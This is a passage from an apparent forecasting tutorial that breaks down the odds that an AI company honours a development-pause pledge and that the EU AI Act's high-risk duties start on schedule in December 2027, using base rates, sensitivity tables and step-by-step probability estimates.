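Suppose these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. The product is 0.07, so a company that would probably honour its promise has only a 7% chance of pausing because of it. The same three numbers give the chance of every other ending:

| Ending | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The company drops or guts the pledge first | $1 - 0.5$ | 50% |
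| The pledge survives, but nobody declares the trigger met | $0.5 \times 0.8$ | 40% |
| The company declares the trigger met and pauses | $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.7$ | 7% |
| The company declares the trigger met and carries on | $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.3$ | 3% |

"Will the company break its pledge?" and "Will the company pause as it promised?" should therefore both get low probabilities. A critic who quotes the 7% and a spokesperson who quotes the 3% may have the same beliefs.

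All three inputs are invented, but there is some evidence for the first. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks that companies had published. According to reviewers whose findings Axios covered, at least four of those eight developers had retreated by July 2026. If a weakened pledge counts as gone, the survival rate over those seven months was no more than about half. But the retreats probably weren't independent, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

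The second factor depends on the wording of the trigger. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. For biological weapons, "High" means giving novices meaningful help with known threats, and "Critical" includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI has already rated models as High, so a forecaster could give that trigger a probability near 1, but the pledge attached to it only delays a release. Meta's promise to stop development had more conditions. It applied only if Meta assessed that a model had reached the critical threshold and that Meta couldn't reduce the risk, and the threshold depended partly on how far the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If each of those three conditions had a 60% chance of being met, given that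 the ones before it were met, the chance of all three would be about 22%.

The company also decides whether to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. The 0.2 probability of a declaration might be a 50% chance that a model crosses the threshold, times a 40% chance that the company then declares it. On those figures, and ignoring false alarms, there is a $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 15\%$ chance that a model crosses the threshold while the pledge is in force and the company doesn't declare it. That is five times the chance of an open breach, and outsiders might never find out about it.

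To see which factor dominates, the forecaster can move each one across a plausible range and leave the others alone.

| Factor | Best guess | Range | Chance of a promised pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge still in force | 0.5 | 0.3–0.7 | 4–10% |
| Trigger declared met | 0.2 | 0.05–0.4 | 2–14% |
| Company complies | 0.7 | 0.4–0.9 | 4–9% |

The trigger matters most here because it is the smallest and least certain factor. Even perfect compliance would raise the answer only from 7% to 10%, though public argument tends to be about the third factor, whether a company can be trusted. But if a company has already declared a threshold met, the trigger factor is 1 and trust matters a great deal.

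When two events are related, multiplying their overall probabilities gives the wrong chance that both happen. A company has most reason to drop a pledge just as its models approach the threshold. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model reaches the threshold, and the pledge survives in 30% of those futures and 63% of the others. The chance that the pledge is in force when it is needed is $0.4 \times 0.3 = 12\%$. The pledge survives in about half of all futures, so multiplying the overall probabilities would give $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$.

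Companies can also pause without a pledge, as Anthropic did in November 2026. If the company in the example has a 10% chance of pausing for some other reason when the pledge doesn't make it pause, its total chance of pausing is $0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.10 \approx 16\%$. Market questions are usually about this total chance, and often about any company at all. In May 2026 a very thinly traded play-money market, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, stood at 25% for the period before 2027. That figure doesn't estimate whether a company would keep a pledge, because pauses without a pledge also count. The market counts delayed product releases if safety is the main reason. Anthropic's delay may therefore settle it, if the judge accepts that Anthropic has a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion, as the market requires.

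### Will the EU's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027?

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of the duties for the first group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the second from August 2027 to August 2028.

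This event differs from a company's pledge in one important way. If OpenAI does nothing, it misses its roadmap deadline, but if EU lawmakers do nothing, the duties start on time. The forecast is therefore about whether lawmakers will pass a second postponement before December 2027. (A court could also intervene, but that seems remote.)

The resolution criteria need to cover partial delays. Under a sensible rule, the answer is yes only if the duties legally apply on 2 December 2027 to new systems in every area of use that the Act lists. If lawmakers exempt hiring software for another year, the answer is no. The answer doesn't depend on whether any regulator enforces the rules that day.

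Even if the answer is yes, many systems would remain outside the rules. Systems already on the EU market by then fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a single copy of a model in November 2027 can therefore go on selling identical copies without meeting the duties. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Estimating how many hiring tools will meet the new standard in 2028 would require a separate question.

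### What the Act's earlier dates suggest

The AI Act took effect in stages, which provide a small class of past cases. The dates below come from the regulation and from European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The similarity values are invented, with higher values for duties that rely on technical standards.

| Original date | Rules | Outcome | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
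| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices | Started on time | 0.2 |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, governance, most penalties | Started on time | 0.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules | Started on time | 0.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk uses | Postponed 16 months | 0.8 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Started on time | 0.3 |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk products | Postponed 12 months | 0.7 |

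Four of the six dates held, which gives a base rate of 67%. That rate fails nearly every stability condition. Even if the six cases were independent, they would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 22% to 96%, and they aren't independent, because one amendment caused both postponements. The rate also changes if the class is split by whether the rules relied on standards, since none of the two dates for rules that did held, compared with all four of the others. The first delay may also affect the probability of a second. Companies that expect another delay will prepare less and then lobby harder for it, though lawmakers may be embarrassed to ask for more time again.

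Similarity weighting leans towards the two postponed dates:

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3}{2.6} \approx 0.42.$$

But those two postponements were a single decision. Leaving out the one for products raises the figure to $1.1/1.9 \approx 0.58$. The forecast is not very useful by itself, because it changes by 16 percentage points depending on whether that decision is counted once or twice.

Laws on other subjects could enlarge the class. The European Union's *Regulation 2025 2439* (2025) postponed parts of its chemical-labelling law to 2027 and 2028. Postponements are easier to find than on-time starts, because each one produces a new law with its own title and press coverage, and a law that starts on time produces neither. A forecaster will therefore collect too many postponements unless she first lists the laws and then checks what happened to each.

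The most relevant class would contain only laws that the EU had already postponed once. The EU's MiFID II financial-market rules began to apply on their second date, in January 2018, while lawmakers postponed the deforestation law a second time. Two remembered examples aren't enough to estimate a rate, but they show that a second delay isn't inevitable after a first.

### What has changed since the first delay

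Lawmakers blamed the first delay mainly on a lack of standards, guidance and national authorities. The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the Act. In May 2023 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked the European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

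Several countries were also late in appointing their market regulators. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they had yet to do so by July 2026, though others, including Italy and Ireland, had. If either problem persists into the summer of 2027, lawmakers will hear the same complaints that persuaded them the first time.

They will also face people who never liked the duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time. If she is right that the substance hardly changed, most of the reasons for opposing it remain, and some companies will want a rewrite more than a delay. A rewrite would probably require a delay too.

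On the other side, the companies and standards bodies have sixteen extra months, and the amendment's preamble calls for the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, expressly to avoid further delays. That is itself a vague pledge, so it deserves only a little weight.

Lawmakers also rejected a more flexible design and set fixed dates in the final text. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes the Commission's first proposal, in which the duties for high-risk uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, or in December 2027 at the latest. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but if the standards are late, postponing the duties requires a new law.

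No proposal for a second delay seems to have surfaced by early December 2026. This is weaker evidence against a delay than it sounds, because the deadline is still a year away and there was no proposal a year before the first deadline either. The Commission published its proposal for the first delay on 19 November 2025, about eight and a half months before that deadline. The amendment came into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. At the same speed, a second amendment would need a proposal by about 27 March 2027, though lawmakers can move faster when they agree.

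This timetable suggests splitting the forecast into two steps, as for the pause pledge. Suppose the Commission has a 20% chance of proposing a delay by the end of March 2027 and a 15% chance of proposing one later. Suppose also that lawmakers would pass an early proposal in time with probability 0.9 and a late one with probability 0.7. The chance of a second postponement is

$$0.20 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.7 \approx 0.29,$$

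so the duties have about a 72% chance of starting on time. These four numbers are judgements, and someone more impressed by the standards bodies' record could reasonably use 30% and 20% for the two proposals, which would give 59%. Someone who thinks the Commission has no appetite for another fight might use 10% for each and get 84%.

### Possible start dates and the range

Here is a possibility distribution over start dates, in which each number is a judgement of the upper limit on probability.

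| Duties for high-risk uses start | Possibility |
|---|---|
| On 2 December 2027 | 1 |
| Later, but by 2 August 2028 | 0.45 |
| Between then and the end of 2029 | 0.3 |
| After 2029, or never | 0.1 |

August 2028 is the most plausible alternative because the duties for products start then, and lawmakers might prefer a single date for both sets of duties. A second delay as long as the first would end in April 2029, which falls in the third row. An on-time start has a necessity of 0.55, so its probability is between 55% and 100%. The table also implies at least a 70% chance that the duties start by 2 August 2028 and at least a 90% chance that they start by the end of 2029. A company deciding when to hire compliance staff may find those two figures more useful than the chance of a start on one particular day.

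There seems to be no published expert or market forecast of the date. The outputs so far are these, with the Seoul scores alongside:

| Method | Seoul frameworks: Brier score | EU duties: chance of starting on time |
|---|---|---|
| One base rate for all cases | 0.243 | 67% |
| Base rate in a narrower class | 0.175 | 0% |
| Similarity weighting | 0.192 | 42% or 58% |
| Possibility distribution | Not scored | 55–100% |
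| Separate judgements of each step | Not attempted | 72% |
| Published human forecast | None known | None known |

Narrowing the reference class gave the best Seoul forecast in the table but gives the worst one for the EU. The six Forum members had reasons to publish that the other companies lacked, and the 74% and 41% are based on sixteen scored companies. The EU's 0% is based on two dates that a single amendment moved, which is too little evidence to justify a forecast of zero.

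A reasonable range for the EU date is 55% to 80%, with about 70% as a single figure. This estimate is higher than the similarity-weighted numbers because those leave out the extra sixteen months and the fact that the duties start unless lawmakers act. The range stops at 80% because the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines and most of their standards are unfinished.

The forecast should change a lot in the spring. If the Commission proposes a delay by the end of March 2027, the two-step calculation gives a 10% chance of an on-time start. If it doesn't, the chance of a later proposal becomes $0.15/0.80 \approx 19\%$, and the chance of an on-time start rises to about 87%.
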